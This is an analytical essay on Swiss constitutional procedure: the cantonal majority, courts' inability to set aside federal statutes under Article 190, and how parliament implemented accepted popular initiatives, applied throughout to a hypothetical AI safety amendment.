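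Sager and Vatter calculate that about 9% of eligible voters could be enough to block an amendment. Since this takes about half the voters in each small canton, those cantons must hold about 18% of the electorate, although they have half of the cantonal votes. In this hypothetical case, the other 91% vote yes and the amendment still fails. The figure has been stable, as the written reasons for a 1993 reform proposal also gave 9% (entscheidsuche.ch, 1993). For each percentage point that the small cantons' share of the electorate shrinks, the minority needed falls by half a point.

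In January 2021, just under 27,000 people were eligible to vote in Uri and more than 950,000 in Zurich, according to Schuler (2021). If everyone had voted, about 13,500 people in Uri could have cancelled out a unanimous vote in Zurich in the count of cantons.

No real vote looks like this, because opinion never divides so neatly along cantonal borders. Sager and Vatter therefore also give an actual blocking minority, less than 18% of those who voted, for the June 1994 vote on easier naturalisation for young foreigners. Far more people than that voted no nationwide, so the figure presumably counts only the no votes in the cantons needed to defeat the article.

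The national no share is more useful for judging how safe an adopted text would be. Opponents of the family article won just under 46% of the vote in 2013. One claim in a 1995 parliamentary debate (entscheidsuche.ch, 1995) was that the people and the cantons could in practice disagree only when the yes share was between 50% and 55%. If that is right, the cantonal majority could save an AI article from repeal if 52% of voters wanted to drop it, but not if 60% did.

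The range may be somewhat wider. In 1999, 59% of voters accepted the completely revised constitution, but only 12 full cantons and two half-cantons did, according to Oesch's *Constitutional Law*. That made 13 cantonal votes, one more than necessary. If two of those full cantons had voted no, the constitution would have failed even though almost three-fifths of voters supported it. But the initiative to restrict fireworks won 59.8% of voters and every canton in November 2026, so one can't infer much about the cantonal result from the national share without knowing where the support is.

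### The initiatives that won the people and lost the cantons

By the end of 2020, only two popular initiatives had won a majority of voters but failed to win a majority of cantons. One, in 1955, concerned protection for tenants and consumers. The other was the responsible business initiative of November 2020, which would have made companies based in Switzerland more widely liable for human rights and environmental abuses in their business abroad.

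The responsible business initiative won 50.7% of the vote, a lead of about 37,500 votes according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system*. The cantons rejected it by 14.5 to 8.5, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehr-Abstimmungen*. It needed 3.5 more cantonal votes, so a few thousand more supporters in one canton would not have changed the result.

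Sager and Vatter analyse the 1955 initiative and the eight proposals from the authorities that had failed in the same way by 2013. Schwyz, Aargau and the two Appenzells rejected all nine. Lucerne, Uri, Obwalden, Nidwalden and Schaffhausen rejected eight. Zurich, the most populous canton, was the only one to accept all nine. Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Ticino and Neuchâtel accepted eight, and Bern and Geneva seven. So in 1955, Zurich voted to protect tenants and consumers, while Schwyz, Aargau and the Appenzells helped to defeat the initiative.

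Sager and Vatter describe a stable coalition of eight small central and eastern cantons (Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Glarus, Zug and the two Appenzells) and three mid-sized German-speaking ones (Aargau, St. Gallen and Lucerne). Together these eleven cantons have nine of the 23 cantonal votes, so they need only 2.5 more to defeat any amendment. An initiative that loses all eleven has to win 12 of the other 14 votes.

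Their article appeared seven years before the responsible business vote, so it can't show whether the whole coalition held in 2020. The opposition had 14.5 canton votes, far more than nine, so it must have included cantons outside the coalition. The yes side won the national popular vote with only 8.5 cantons, so those cantons must have been more populous on average than the no cantons, or more strongly in favour than the no cantons were against.

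The 2020 initiative is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety article, because it too would have placed costly duties on companies to prevent harm. An AI campaign would have natural allies in the cities and might collect its signatures there quickly. With that support it could win the national popular vote and still fail to win a majority of cantons. It would do better to find out early whether its text appeals to voters in mid-sized cantons such as Aargau, St. Gallen and Lucerne. Each of them has the same single vote as Zurich, and their voters are more likely to be undecided on such a question than voters in a city that already leans towards yes.

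Two cases are limited evidence, and they don't show that rural cantons reject every restriction on business. The fireworks initiative, which bans the sale of a product nationwide, won all 26 cantons despite the objection that existing cantonal and local rules were enough. Voters could easily picture the benefit of less noise for people and animals. The harm that an AI article would prevent is harder to see in advance, and the campaign would have to make it equally concrete to voters in Glarus and Geneva.

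The same geography affects how well an adopted article would survive. The cantons that usually decide these votes have mostly used their power to stop reforms, but they might still support a repeal. Many of them may have disliked the article from the start, and they might readily vote to delete it because that would reduce federal regulation. If they did, the requirement for a cantonal majority would do little to protect the article, and its survival would depend on the national vote. An article adopted with support from all kinds of canton would be much safer than one adopted with a bare majority of 12.

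### The argument over the cantonal majority

The cantonal majority goes back to the civil war of 1847, in which the more populous liberal cantons defeated the Sonderbund, a separate alliance of Catholic conservative cantons. The founders of the federal state then made constitutional change difficult so that the winners could not simply outvote the losers. The rule had little practical effect for about a hundred years. Of the nine votes up to 2013 in which the popular and cantonal majorities disagreed, seven took place in roughly the last four decades of that period.

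Supporters say the rule protects regions that would otherwise have little influence. Karin Keller-Sutter, then justice minister, praised it for this after the 2020 vote, and Swissinfo reports that parliament and almost all political parties shared her view. A more precise version of the argument, from the 1995 debate, is that a minority of 45% to 50% with most of the cantons on its side has a fair claim to stop a transfer of power from the cantons to the Confederation. Swissinfo adds that, because Switzerland has no constitutional court, the need to win a majority of cantons also restrains extreme or unrealistic initiatives.

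This last argument matters for an AI safety campaign because the duties would be hard to remove if they turned out badly. A rule that binds everyone for decades should arguably have support in more than one kind of place. The argument about transfers of power is weaker here, because an AI article would give the Confederation a new task but would mostly restrict companies and take little power from the cantons.

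Critics object that the double majority gives votes unequal weight. Supporters of the 1993 reform calculated that a no vote from Appenzell Innerrhoden had weighed as much as 11 from Zurich in 1848, and as much as 38 by 1993. Sager and Vatter put the ratio at about 44 to 1 in 2013. The gap widened because Zurich's population had increased fivefold since the federal state was founded, while Appenzell Innerrhoden's had barely changed.

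Sager and Vatter accept that the rule still does what its founders wanted, since the cantons of the old Sonderbund benefit most, but argue that it protects the wrong minorities for a modern country. French-speaking cantons and Italian-speaking Ticino usually end up on the losing side. City dwellers are especially weak because small cantons can outvote them nationally and rural voters can outvote them within their own canton. They add that the rule blocks reforms that have little to do with federalism and matter mainly to the 75% of the population living in cities and their suburbs.

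A proposal that fails to win a majority of cantons can also fail when it is tried again. The naturalisation article failed this way in 1994, and a revised version failed again in 2004. An AI campaign that lost narrowly on the cantons could not count on winning a second vote.

Critics have proposed several reforms:

- Two-thirds to block: opponents would need 15.5 cantonal votes, instead of 11.5, to defeat a text that most voters accept. The Greens proposed this the day after the responsible business vote, and the 1993 proposal had the same threshold. By the 1993 calculation, the smallest theoretical blocking minority would rise from 9% to at least 17.4%.
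- Popular override: the cantonal majority would no longer apply if more than 55% of voters said yes.
- Weighted votes: large cantons would have three votes, medium-sized ones two and small ones one. The National Council rejected a proposal to weight the cantons by population by 90 votes to 54, as Hirter, in *Vorstösse zur Abschwächung des klassischen Ständemehrs*, reports.
- Full votes for Basel: Basel-Stadt asked parliament in January 2025 to give both Basel cantons a whole vote, a request that Staatspolitische Kommission des Ständerates' *Massnahmen zur Aufwertung der beiden ehemaligen Halbkantone Basel-Stadt und Basel-Landschaft* (2025) examined. There would then be 24 cantonal votes, and an amendment would need 12.5.
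- Abolition: a majority of voters would be enough.

The two-thirds rule would have changed the result in 2020. The responsible business initiative would now be in the constitution, because 14.5 cantons opposed it, one short of the 15.5 needed to block it. The rule would also reverse both of the invented votes on AI. The article with 53% and 10.5 cantons would pass, because only 12.5 cantons opposed it, but so would the later repeal with 55% and 11 cantons, because only 12 cantons opposed that. A campaign that had the cantonal majority relaxed to help its text pass would also make it easier for opponents to repeal that text.

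None of these reforms is likely soon. Each would amend the constitution, so a majority of the cantons would have to accept it, and the small cantons have no reason to give up their influence.

### The price of protection

The popular majority defeats far more initiatives than the cantonal majority does. According to the figures in Caroni and Vatter's *Vom Ventil zum Wahlkampfinstrument* (2016), 181 initiatives had failed at the vote by the end of May 2016, and only the one from 1955 had won a majority of voters. The average initiative gets a yes share of about 30%, so most fail on the popular vote alone.

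The compulsory popular vote would therefore probably protect an adopted article more than the count of cantons would. How much protection it would give is harder to estimate. The poor record of initiatives doesn't help predict whether a repeal would pass, because initiatives usually go to the vote against parliament's advice, whereas parliament would support a repeal it had proposed. Official backing doesn't guarantee success, though. On the day voters accepted easier arms exports, 55.2% of them rejected the government's proposal to raise value-added tax.

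A campaign can improve its odds by accepting a direct counter-proposal, which is a text written by parliament. Caroni and Vatter cite estimates that these succeed about half the time, compared with a long-run average of about one in ten for initiatives. A counter-proposal is just as well protected once adopted, but parliament chooses the words, and Sager and Vatter observe that the cantonal majority influences amendments while the authorities are still drafting them. The drafters may therefore drop the most demanding duties to win 12 cantons.

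A committee that insists on its own wording keeps those duties in its initiative, but the initiative is less likely to pass. If it fails, there will be no new constitutional text for the double majority to protect, and any Swiss AI rules will be in statutes and ordinances that parliament and the Federal Council can change.

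## Can a court stop a statute that departs from the text?

Swiss courts usually can't stop a federal statute that departs from the constitution. Article 190 of the constitution requires the Federal Supreme Court and all other courts to "apply the federal acts and international law", in the Swiss Parliament's manual's translation. It makes no exception for federal acts (statutes) that conflict with the constitution. Parliament can't delete an AI safety article unless the people and the cantons agree, but it can pass an implementing law that requires less than the article does, and the courts then have to apply that law.

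### How the weaker law wins

Suppose voters accept an article that bars companies from releasing an advanced AI model until an independent body has tested it. The duty could then lose its force in five steps.

1. Parliament passes an implementing law that lets companies with a good safety record test their own models.
2. Opponents look for a way to challenge it. Article 189 bars them from attacking an act of parliament directly in the Federal Supreme Court unless a statute allows it. They have to wait for a decision under the law, such as permission to release a particular model, and then find someone whom that decision affects more than the general public.
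3. The judges try to read the law in a way that fits the constitution. If "good safety record" is vague, they may interpret it so strictly that few companies qualify.
4. If the exemption is too clear for that, the judges may state in their ruling that it violates the constitution.
5. They apply it anyway, and the company releases a model that nobody outside has tested.

The second step could by itself be a serious obstacle. A citizen who fears a dangerous model may have no decision to appeal against, unlike a company that has been fined.

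Article 190 limits what courts can do about an unconstitutional statute, but it doesn't permit parliament to pass one. Epiney (2013), in *Das Verhältnis von Völkerrecht und Landesrecht aus der Sicht des Bundesgerichts*, argues that parliament must follow the constitution as the Federal Supreme Court interprets it, even where the court's remarks were not needed to decide the case. No court can enforce this legal duty against a clearly worded statute.

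Ordinances have less protection, because Article 190 does not mention them. If the Federal Council created the exemption for self-testing on its own, a court could refuse to apply it in a particular case. An exemption is therefore safest if the statute contains it or expressly allows the Federal Council to grant it.

### When the text works without a law

According to Epiney, the Federal Supreme Court treats a treaty provision as directly applicable only if it concerns the rights or duties of individuals, is clear enough to decide a case, and addresses the authorities that decide such cases. The court looks for much the same qualities in constitutional text. A paper by the Swiss federal administration gives two examples from the constitution: the sentence on how employment law treats the national holiday, and the rule on expelling foreigners who endanger the country's security.

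Direct applicability matters most in the years before an implementing law exists, when a court has only the new article and the older statutes to apply. The article applies at once if it is precise enough, as the court found for part of the article limiting second homes. Otherwise, the older statutes continue to apply and the vote changes little in practice.

Whether an article applies directly also affects how quickly parliament acts. A majority that dislikes a directly applicable ban has a reason to act quickly, because the ban stays in force in its strictest form until parliament legislates. If the article depends on an implementing law, the same majority benefits from delay.

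| Situation | What the court applies |
|---|---|
| No implementing law, and the article is directly applicable | The article |
| No implementing law, and the article is too open | The older statutes |
| An implementing law with vague wording | The law, read as closely to the article as its wording allows |
| An implementing law that is clearly weaker than the article | The law |

A sentence telling the Confederation to protect people from dangerous AI would clearly be too open to apply directly. A ban on releasing a well-defined kind of model might be precise enough. A duty of outside testing would be harder to apply, because someone has to decide who does the testing and what counts as a pass.

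### The deportation initiative

On 28 November 2010 voters accepted an initiative to expel foreigners convicted of certain offences, including drug trafficking. Under the new text, as humanrights.ch (2015) reproduces it, these people lose their right of residence whatever their status under immigration law. Most legal scholars, including Epiney, had understood this to mean automatic expulsion, regardless of a person's circumstances.

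The Federal Supreme Court considered the new article before parliament had written an implementing law. A Macedonian man had come to Switzerland as a child in 1994 to join his family. After he was convicted of a serious drug offence, the authorities in the canton of Thurgau revoked his settlement permit. The existing statute on foreign nationals allowed revocation only if it was proportionate. On 12 October 2012, the court ruled in BGE 139 I 16 that revoking his permit was disproportionate.

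That left the question of whether the new article required his expulsion anyway. The court held that it did not, for two reasons.

The article was not directly applicable because it described some offences in the terms of the criminal code and others loosely, and left parliament to define the offences. The judges accepted that a few of the offences might be precise enough on their own, but refused to apply those separately because the article was meant to create one coherent system. They also pointed out that the article conflicted with fundamental rights and the principle of proportionality, and that parliament would have to resolve the conflict. Epiney infers that the court is less likely to find a text directly applicable when the text conflicts with other parts of the constitution.

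This reasoning relies on "practical concordance", a method of interpretation that reads constitutional provisions together so that each keeps some effect. According to the summary in legalanthology.ch's *In the Light of International Law unclear Constitutional Rule*, the court regards the constitution as a structure that grew over time and whose parts nobody fully coordinated. A new article does not override older ones merely because it is newer, and its drafters' intent does not settle its meaning. Amarelle's *Contrainte de temps et d'action à la lumière des initiatives populaires* (2014) describes the method as a response to a constitution that is becoming less coherent.

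The court's second reason was that even if the article did require automatic expulsion, it would not apply the article where doing so violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Article 190 requires courts to apply international law, and the judges saw nothing in the new article that changed this. Epiney thinks the court had never stated so clearly that treaties take precedence over later constitutional text. Scholars had disagreed about this, and in 2011 the Federal Council had taken the view that newer constitutional provisions take precedence over treaties if they are directly applicable.

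In a Swiss court, a federal statute or a treaty can override a constitutional article. If the statute and the treaty conflict, the treaty normally prevails unless parliament knowingly accepted the conflict. Even then, a human rights treaty prevails. A person facing expulsion can therefore use a treaty to stop a federal statute. To do the same, supporters of an AI safety article would need a treaty that imposed the article's duties on developers, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not.

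The ruling came while the government was preparing the implementing law. Häfliger (2013), in *Völkerrecht hat Vorrang vor der Ausschaffungsinitiative*, called it a signal to parliament and compared the government's task to squaring the circle. The Federal Council had proposed two versions of the law. One limited expulsion to people sentenced to at least six months in prison and made exceptions for unreasonable hardship or serious violations of human rights. The other covered more offences, applied regardless of sentence length, and made exceptions only for people who would face persecution or torture if sent back.

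Parliament passed the law on 20 March 2015, and it took effect on 1 October 2016, according to a note in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 16 December 2005 on Foreign Nationals* (2005). The law took effect nearly six years after the vote. Expulsion became the rule, but a hardship clause lets judges make an exception in severe cases if the public interest in expulsion does not outweigh the person's interest in staying. Under the wording reproduced by humanrights.ch (2016), judges must also consider the special situation of people born or raised in Switzerland.

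The initiative's text contained no such clause, so its supporters could fairly say that parliament had weakened it. Parliament could answer that the court had already read proportionality into the constitution. Both are right, so this is a poor example of parliament simply ignoring the voters. But it does show that a text can lose some of its force before parliament acts, because judges read it alongside the rest of the constitution.

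An AI safety article could face a milder version of the same problem. Article 27 guarantees economic freedom and Article 5 requires the state to act proportionately, so a company could argue that a total ban on some kind of training should allow exceptions. This argument would be weaker than the one based on family life, and weaker still if the text expressly ruled out exceptions. Epiney notes that the ruling leaves open whether an article can settle such a conflict by clearly stating that it takes priority.

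### Writing the details into the constitution

The Swiss People's Party, which had launched the deportation initiative, launched a second initiative "for the enforcement" of the first before parliament had passed the implementing law. The party tried to write the second text so that parliament would have nothing left to decide.

Swissvotes' *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative* reproduces the text, which reads like a criminal statute. It listed offences by their article numbers in the criminal code and the narcotics act, and required expulsion for them whatever the sentence. A second list covered offences such as assault, brawling and certain burglaries, but only for people who had received a prison sentence or fine in the previous ten years. The text had no hardship clause. It also stated that it was directly applicable and took priority over all international law except a mandatory core, which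 it defined narrowly.

The Swiss Federal Council (2013) told parliament that the initiative was unnecessary, since an implementing law was on its way, and that its definition of mandatory international law was too narrow to be valid. Parliament declared that definition invalid and put the rest to a vote. Voters rejected it in February 2016, and the law with the hardship clause took effect that autumn.

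Even a yes vote might not have made expulsion automatic. Epiney argues that a sentence declaring a text directly applicable is only one indication that it is, because judges still have to decide whether the text is clear enough. Judges might also have read a proportionality requirement into the text, as they had with the first initiative. But the long lists would have made the text clearer, and Epiney's first impression was that much supported direct applicability.

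The result is discouraging for an AI campaign. Voters accepted the short, general text in 2010 and rejected the detailed one less than six years later, so a campaign can't assume that people who approve of a principle will approve of its strictest version. The loss also strengthened the weaker law, because its defenders could now say that voters had rejected a stricter one.

### What opponents of a weak law can still do

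Opponents of a weak law can demand an optional referendum. If they win, the law never takes effect, but a referendum can't replace it with a better one. If the constitutional article on AI is directly applicable, its strict requirements remain in force after the law is blocked. If it isn't, developers have no new duties while parliament starts again, so opponents may have to choose between a weak law and none.

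They can also launch another initiative with more precise wording, but they would have to repeat the whole procedure while the weak law stays in force. The enforcement initiative tried this and failed.

The remaining check is political pressure, such as public criticism, lobbying during the drafting, and votes at the next election. A court ruling can add to this pressure even if the court must apply the weak law, because a finding that parliament violated the constitution embarrasses the majority responsible. The pressure will probably work better when the public can see what effect the change has. Most voters would notice if parliament dropped a ban, but a change in the definition of an advanced model might pass almost unnoticed.

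### The complaint procedure that never took effect

Switzerland came close to creating a legal remedy for one kind of initiative. The general popular initiative, which was in the constitution from 2003 to 2009 but was never used, would have let citizens state an aim and let parliament decide whether to meet it in the constitution or in a statute. Because parliament would write the text, citizens could have complained to the Federal Supreme Court that parliament had disregarded the initiative's content and purpose.

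The reform needed a statute to work, and it failed when parliament had to write one. Tschentscher, in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz*, explains that the statute had to regulate the complaint and also prevent an accepted initiative from failing because the two chambers could not agree on how to carry it out. The bill became so complicated that parliament refused to debate it in 2006. The new instrument was also less attractive because parliament had ignored the Federal Council's proposal to require only 70,000 signatures instead of 100,000. When voters abolished the instrument, they also abolished the complaint, which had never been in force.

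The complaint would not have helped a draft-proposal initiative on AI anyway, because it covered only general popular initiatives. The idea still fits the problem well, because a court would have compared parliament's law with what the people had accepted, and that comparison has no legal consequence today. The comparison would have been easier with an exact constitutional text than with a general aim. But the episode also shows that a constitutional right can be unusable for six years because parliament does not pass the statute it needs.

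### Emergency law

Parliament can also depart from the text through an urgent federal act under Article 165. An urgent act without a basis in the constitution lapses after one year unless the people and the cantons approve it. An act that has such a basis needs only a majority of voters, and only if someone requests a referendum. Parliament itself decides whether an act has a constitutional basis. If it claimed that an exemption for AI companies had one, the courts would still have to apply the act, because Article 190 covers urgent statutes too.

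The Federal Council has its own emergency powers. Under Article 185, it may issue ordinances to counter existing or imminent threats of serious disruption to public order or to internal or external security. Under Article 184, it may issue them when the country's interests in foreign relations require it. These ordinances must be limited in time, but neither article sets a maximum duration. During a major cyberattack, for example, the Federal Council might let power grid operators use a defensive AI model that had not passed the tests the constitution required.

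A court has more freedom to review an emergency ordinance than an urgent statute, because Article 190 doesn't cover ordinances. But its ruling might come after the emergency has ended and the model is already in use. A temporary exemption from a duty to report incidents might do little lasting harm, but a temporary exemption from a ban on release could defeat the ban's purpose, because nobody can reliably recall a model once others have copied it.

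Emergency powers could also serve safety. If an AI system posed an imminent threat to public security, the Federal Council could restrict it immediately under Article 185, even without an AI article.

### Should courts review federal statutes?

The obvious remedy is to delete Article 190, or to change it so that courts can refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes. Parliament has considered this repeatedly. Bühlmann's *Dossier Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit* reports that the National Council voted 94 to 86 in December 2011 to delete the article, after its committee had backed the change by 13 votes to 10 with two abstentions. The Council of States then refused by 27 votes to 17 to take up the proposal. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed that decision in *Die Wirtschaft begrüsst die Beibehaltung des Primats der Demokratie*.

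Two members of the Council of States, Stefan Engler of the Centre party and Mathias Zopfi of the Greens, tried again to introduce constitutional review with motions in 2021. The Federal Council saw no need to reopen the debate. Bühlmann reports in *Ein neuer Anlauf zur Einführung der Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit* that the chamber asked its committee to examine the matter, including whether courts should review emergency powers like those used during the Covid-19 pandemic. The committee split 6 to 6. In September 2022 the Council of States, which represents the cantons, rejected both motions, even though their titles presented them as strengthening federalism as well as fundamental rights.

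Supporters of judicial review argue that a constitution should rank above statutes in practice as well as in theory, and they want better protection for fundamental rights. The present system is hard to defend as consistent, because judges already set aside cantonal laws that violate the federal constitution and can refuse to apply a federal statute that violates a human rights treaty.

Opponents fear that judges would take over decisions that belong to voters and parliament. Langer, in *Supreme Court*, warns that a constitutional court would bring more law into politics and more politics into the law, and does not see the American Supreme Court as a model for Switzerland. Another objection is based on direct democracy. *Gerichtliche Normenkontrolle in der Schweiz* points out that the Swiss "legislature" includes the voters, because they can demand a referendum on any federal statute. A judge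 who set a statute aside might therefore be overruling the people.

This last argument is much weaker when the statute departs from an accepted initiative. The people and the cantons voted for the initiative, but the statute may have become law without a popular vote. A court that enforced the initiative's text would be defending a popular vote against parliament.

Giving courts wider powers of review could also work against an AI safety campaign. Companies could use judicial review too, as xAI did in Colorado, and they have the money and legal standing. Article 190 prevents Swiss courts from setting aside a strict federal AI statute for restricting economic freedom too much. Judges with wider powers also might not enforce an initiative as its sponsors intended. In 2012, judges read the deportation article more mildly than its supporters did.

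A narrower solution would be to add an exception to the AI article itself, telling courts not to apply any federal statute that falls short of it. A constitutional amendment can make exceptions to other constitutional provisions. Epiney considers a similar argument about the enforcement initiative, whose claim to override treaties might count as a special rule that displaces Article 190. Epiney objects that such isolated exceptions fit badly into the constitution and could leave Article 190 with little effect if they multiplied. The objection would be weaker against an AI article, because the exception would set aside weak statutes but not human rights treaties. The clause would also give opponents a new campaign argument, that the initiative would hand power over AI policy to judges.

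## What did parliament do with accepted initiatives?

Since Swiss courts must apply federal statutes, an accepted initiative usually has only as much force as parliament's implementing law gives it. Parliament often has to write that law for a text it opposed. Of the 22 initiatives that voters had accepted by 2015, parliament had opposed 15, recommended five and made no recommendation on the other two (Bühlmann 2015, *Reformbedarf in der direkten Demokratie*).

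Parliament implemented some accepted initiatives much more fully than others. It carried out a detailed article on executive pay almost completely, but the law it passed in response to an article requiring immigration quotas contained no quotas.

### From shelving to weak laws

Weak implementing laws are only one way the authorities have fended off citizen-written text, according to Kley's *Die Umsetzung von Volksinitiativen aus politisch-historischer Sicht*. An earlier way was delay. A statute of 1892 gave parliament one year to take a position on an initiative, but from about 1930 the government and parliament did not act on unwelcome initiatives, in some cases for decades. Parliament wrote off eight as withdrawn once they had lost all relevance. A Social Democratic initiative on press freedom, submitted in 1935, waited 43 years before parliament struck it off the list. The constitutional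 lawyer Zaccaria Giacometti protested that this practice reduced the right of initiative to a right of petition. Parliament gave it up around 1951, when it also extended its deadline to three years.

According to Kley, parliament then began declaring initiatives invalid instead of shelving them. It first did so in 1955, and it has applied the rule on unity of subject matter more strictly to citizens than to itself. In 2004, for example, it held a single vote on a financial equalisation reform that changed 24 constitutional articles. But Kley concedes that parliament has rarely declared initiatives invalid.

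Parliament lost another defence in 1987, when voters gained the right to say yes to both an initiative and a counter-proposal. *Die Wirksamkeit von Volksinitiativen im Bund 1848–2010* (Rohner 2012) shows that parliament answered 68% of initiatives with some kind of counter-proposal from 1964 to May 1987, but only 43% from then until the end of 2010. The drop suggests that the new rule discouraged counter-proposals, but the number of initiatives also rose, so parliament may just have had less time for each.

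The implementing law became more important as voters accepted more initiatives. Bühlmann reports in *Initiatives populaires lancées d'année en année depuis 2007* that eleven of the first 19 successful initiatives passed in 1990 or later.

Kley's clearest example of a weak law is the one parliament passed after voters accepted an initiative for state price monitoring in 1982. The law exempted mortgage interest. The Zurich politician Monika Weber argued unsuccessfully that this gap was a reason to let courts review federal statutes. A consumer federation from French-speaking Switzerland then submitted a second initiative, which expressly covered credit. The Federal Council, which had wanted to include credit from the start, used the opportunity to propose amending the law. Parliament gave way in 1990, and the federation withdrew its initiative because it had got everything it asked for.

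A similar pair of initiatives had already worked in the 1940s. A group from the canton of Vaud submitted both in July 1946. One proposed limits on parliament's use of emergency legislation, and the other proposed an expiry date for the government's wartime powers. In 1949 voters narrowly accepted the limits on emergency legislation, against the advice of all the large parties. Parliament then had to expect the other initiative to pass too, and it agreed to end the wartime powers by the end of 1952.

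These cases make the enforcement initiative of 2016, which failed at the ballot, look less typical. A second initiative can work as a threat without going to a vote if parliament thinks it might win. An AI safety committee would therefore have good reason to keep its organisation and donors together after a successful vote.

### What the larger studies measured

Kley argues from selected examples. Rohner examined all 262 initiatives for a partial revision of the constitution that had run their course by the end of 2010, and graded each from 0 to 5:

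| Grade | Meaning | Initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only other effects | 22 |
| 1 | Activation | 116 |
| 2 | Small success | 41 |
| 3 | Medium success | 49 |
| 4 | Extensive success | 16 |
| 5 | Full success | 18 |

The table supports an optimistic view of initiatives, since 124 of the 262 achieved at least a small success even though voters had accepted only 18. Voters rejected all 41 initiatives at grade 2, but parliament had answered each with an indirect counter-proposal that took effect.

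The 18 initiatives graded as full successes are the same 18 that voters accepted. They include the price monitoring initiative, although parliament's first law left out mortgage interest. The top grade therefore reflects a win at the ballot, and an AI campaign can't learn from the study how much of a winning text survives afterwards.

Bettina Stauffer's master's thesis at the University of Bern (2012) found, as Bühlmann reports, that parliament had carried out none of the 19 initiatives accepted by then both to the letter and without criticism from the initiative's committee. That standard is very demanding, because a committee that got almost everything it wanted will probably still complain about the rest. The finding shows that some dilution is normal, but not how much is lost, which has to be judged from particular texts. Nagihan Musliu has since written a Zurich doctoral thesis on how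 initiatives are implemented, *Die Umsetzung eidgenössischer Volksinitiativen* (2019).

### Moors: a ban with its exceptions written in

In the 1980s the army planned a training ground on a moor at Rothenthurm, in the canton of Schwyz. Opponents launched an initiative to protect all moors of national importance, and 57.8% of voters accepted it on 6 December 1987. The text, now Article 78(5) of the constitution, forbids building on these moors and adds that "no changes may be made to the land". It allows only facilities that serve to protect the moors or to continue existing farming.

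The initiative set no deadline for a statute, but it required anyone who put up a structure after 1 June 1983 that conflicted with the protection to remove it at their own expense. The army therefore could not avoid the protection by starting construction before the vote. An AI article would face a harder version of this problem with models that companies release during the campaign.

Parliament passed the implementing rules in March 1995, more than seven years after the vote. They are milder than the constitution in one respect. In moor landscapes, the wider areas around the bogs, the constitution permits only uses that actively serve the landscape's protection or existing farming, while the statute permits uses compatible with the landscape's typical features. Under Article 190, the courts must apply the milder rule.

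Even so, the ban has stopped large projects. In 2012 the Federal Supreme Court blocked the canton of Zurich's plan for a motorway through a protected moor landscape near Wetzikon. The constitutional text is still in force with its original exceptions.

The ban covers only moors that the Federal Council has officially listed, so its reach depends on where the government draws the boundaries. An AI article that banned the release of "especially dangerous" models would need a similar list or test, and whoever controlled it would largely decide which models the ban covered.

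### Alpine freight: a strict text and a later treaty

The Alpine initiative required goods in transit through the Alps to travel "from border to border" by rail. It gave the authorities ten years to complete the shift and banned any increase in transit road capacity. Voters accepted it on 20 February 1994 with 51.9% in favour.

Kley thinks the text secured its own enforcement almost perfectly. It required the Federal Council to order the necessary measures by ordinance, so parliament could not delay them. Exceptions were allowed only if unavoidable, and they needed a statute, which opponents could challenge in a referendum, so loosening the rules was harder than tightening them.

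When the ten-year period ended in February 2004, many trucks were still crossing the Alps in transit. Switzerland had signed a land transport agreement with the European Community in 1999 that was an obstacle to forcing all transit freight onto the railways. The Federal Council turned to other measures, including a charge on heavy vehicles, better railways and support for combined road and rail transport.

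A statute of 2008 then set a target of 650,000 truck journeys across the Alps a year, which the country was to reach two years after the Gotthard rail tunnel opened. The tunnel opened in 2016. In 2023 there were still more than 900,000 journeys, well below the peak of about 1.4 million in 2000 but far above the target. (The target also counts domestic trucks, which the initiative did not cover.)

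The ban on extra road capacity has come under pressure too. In 2016, 57% of voters approved a statute allowing a second road tunnel at the Gotthard. The statute permits only one lane of traffic in each tunnel, which formally keeps the capacity the same. A later parliament could open the other lanes by changing only the statute, and opponents argued that it would be tempted to do so once the tunnel existed.

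Kley gives two explanations for the outcome that are hard to reconcile. One is that the authorities did not refuse to carry out the text but faced difficult facts. The other is that they were unwilling to carry out even a perfectly secured initiative. The dates partly support both. The treaty was a real constraint by 2004, but the government had negotiated it five years after the vote, when the constitution already contained a rule on transit freight. Voters shared the responsibility, because they approved the treaty in May 2000 as part of a package of seven agreements.

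### Second homes: a number that judges could use

On 11 March 2012, 50.6% of voters accepted an initiative limiting second homes to 20% of the homes in any commune (Widmer and Milic 2012, *Analyse der eidg. Abstimmung vom 11. März 2012*). If no statute was in force after two years, the Federal Council had to issue the necessary rules by ordinance. Any building permit for a second home granted between 1 January 2013 and the date implementing rules took effect would be void.

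This left it unclear whether the limit applied between the vote and the end of 2012. Owners in mountain resorts rushed to get permits, arguing that it did not apply yet. The conservation group Helvetia Nostra, which was close to the campaign, challenged many of these permits. In May 2013 the Federal Supreme Court decided that the limit had applied since the day of the vote in communes already above 20%. Courts could cancel permits from 2012 if someone objected, but the permits were not automatically void. The judges also confirmed that conservation groups could bring such cases.

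The ruling best illustrates what direct applicability can do. Builders in the affected communes could no longer count on keeping their permits, even though parliament had not yet passed a law. The ruling depended on someone having the right to sue, which an AI article might need to grant explicitly.

Parliament passed the Second Homes Act on 20 March 2015, and it took effect at the start of 2016. It kept the ban on ordinary new second homes in communes above the limit but added exceptions, such as flats that owners rent to tourists through organised schemes. Homes that existed before the vote remained free of restrictions on their use. In 2024 parliament further loosened the rules for these older homes. An owner who demolishes one can now rebuild it up to 30% larger and divide it into additional dwellings, without having to find permanent residents.

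In 2015, Kley compared the initiative with the Alpine initiative and considered much of it unfulfilled. This seems too harsh, because the statute still largely meets the central demand, which was to stop the spread of new holiday homes in communes that already had too many. But the 2024 change shows how parliament can weaken a rule once it is in place. Parliament kept the 20% figure and enlarged an exception, in a technical amendment that few people outside the mountain regions would have noticed.

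### Executive pay: the government writes first

The entrepreneur Thomas Minder launched an initiative against excessive pay at listed companies, and about 68% of voters and every canton accepted it on 3 March 2013. It requires shareholders to vote every year on "the total amount of all remuneration" for the board and the top managers. It bans severance payments, payments in advance and bonuses for buying or selling companies. It also sets penalties of up to three years in prison and a fine of up to six years' pay.

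A transitional clause required the Federal Council to issue implementing rules within a year, to apply until parliament passed a statute. The Council finished its ordinance in November 2013, and it took effect on 1 January 2014. Parliament's reform of company law, which moved the rules into statutes, did not pass until 2020 and took effect in 2023. If the initiative had relied on parliament alone, shareholders might have waited almost ten years for a binding vote.

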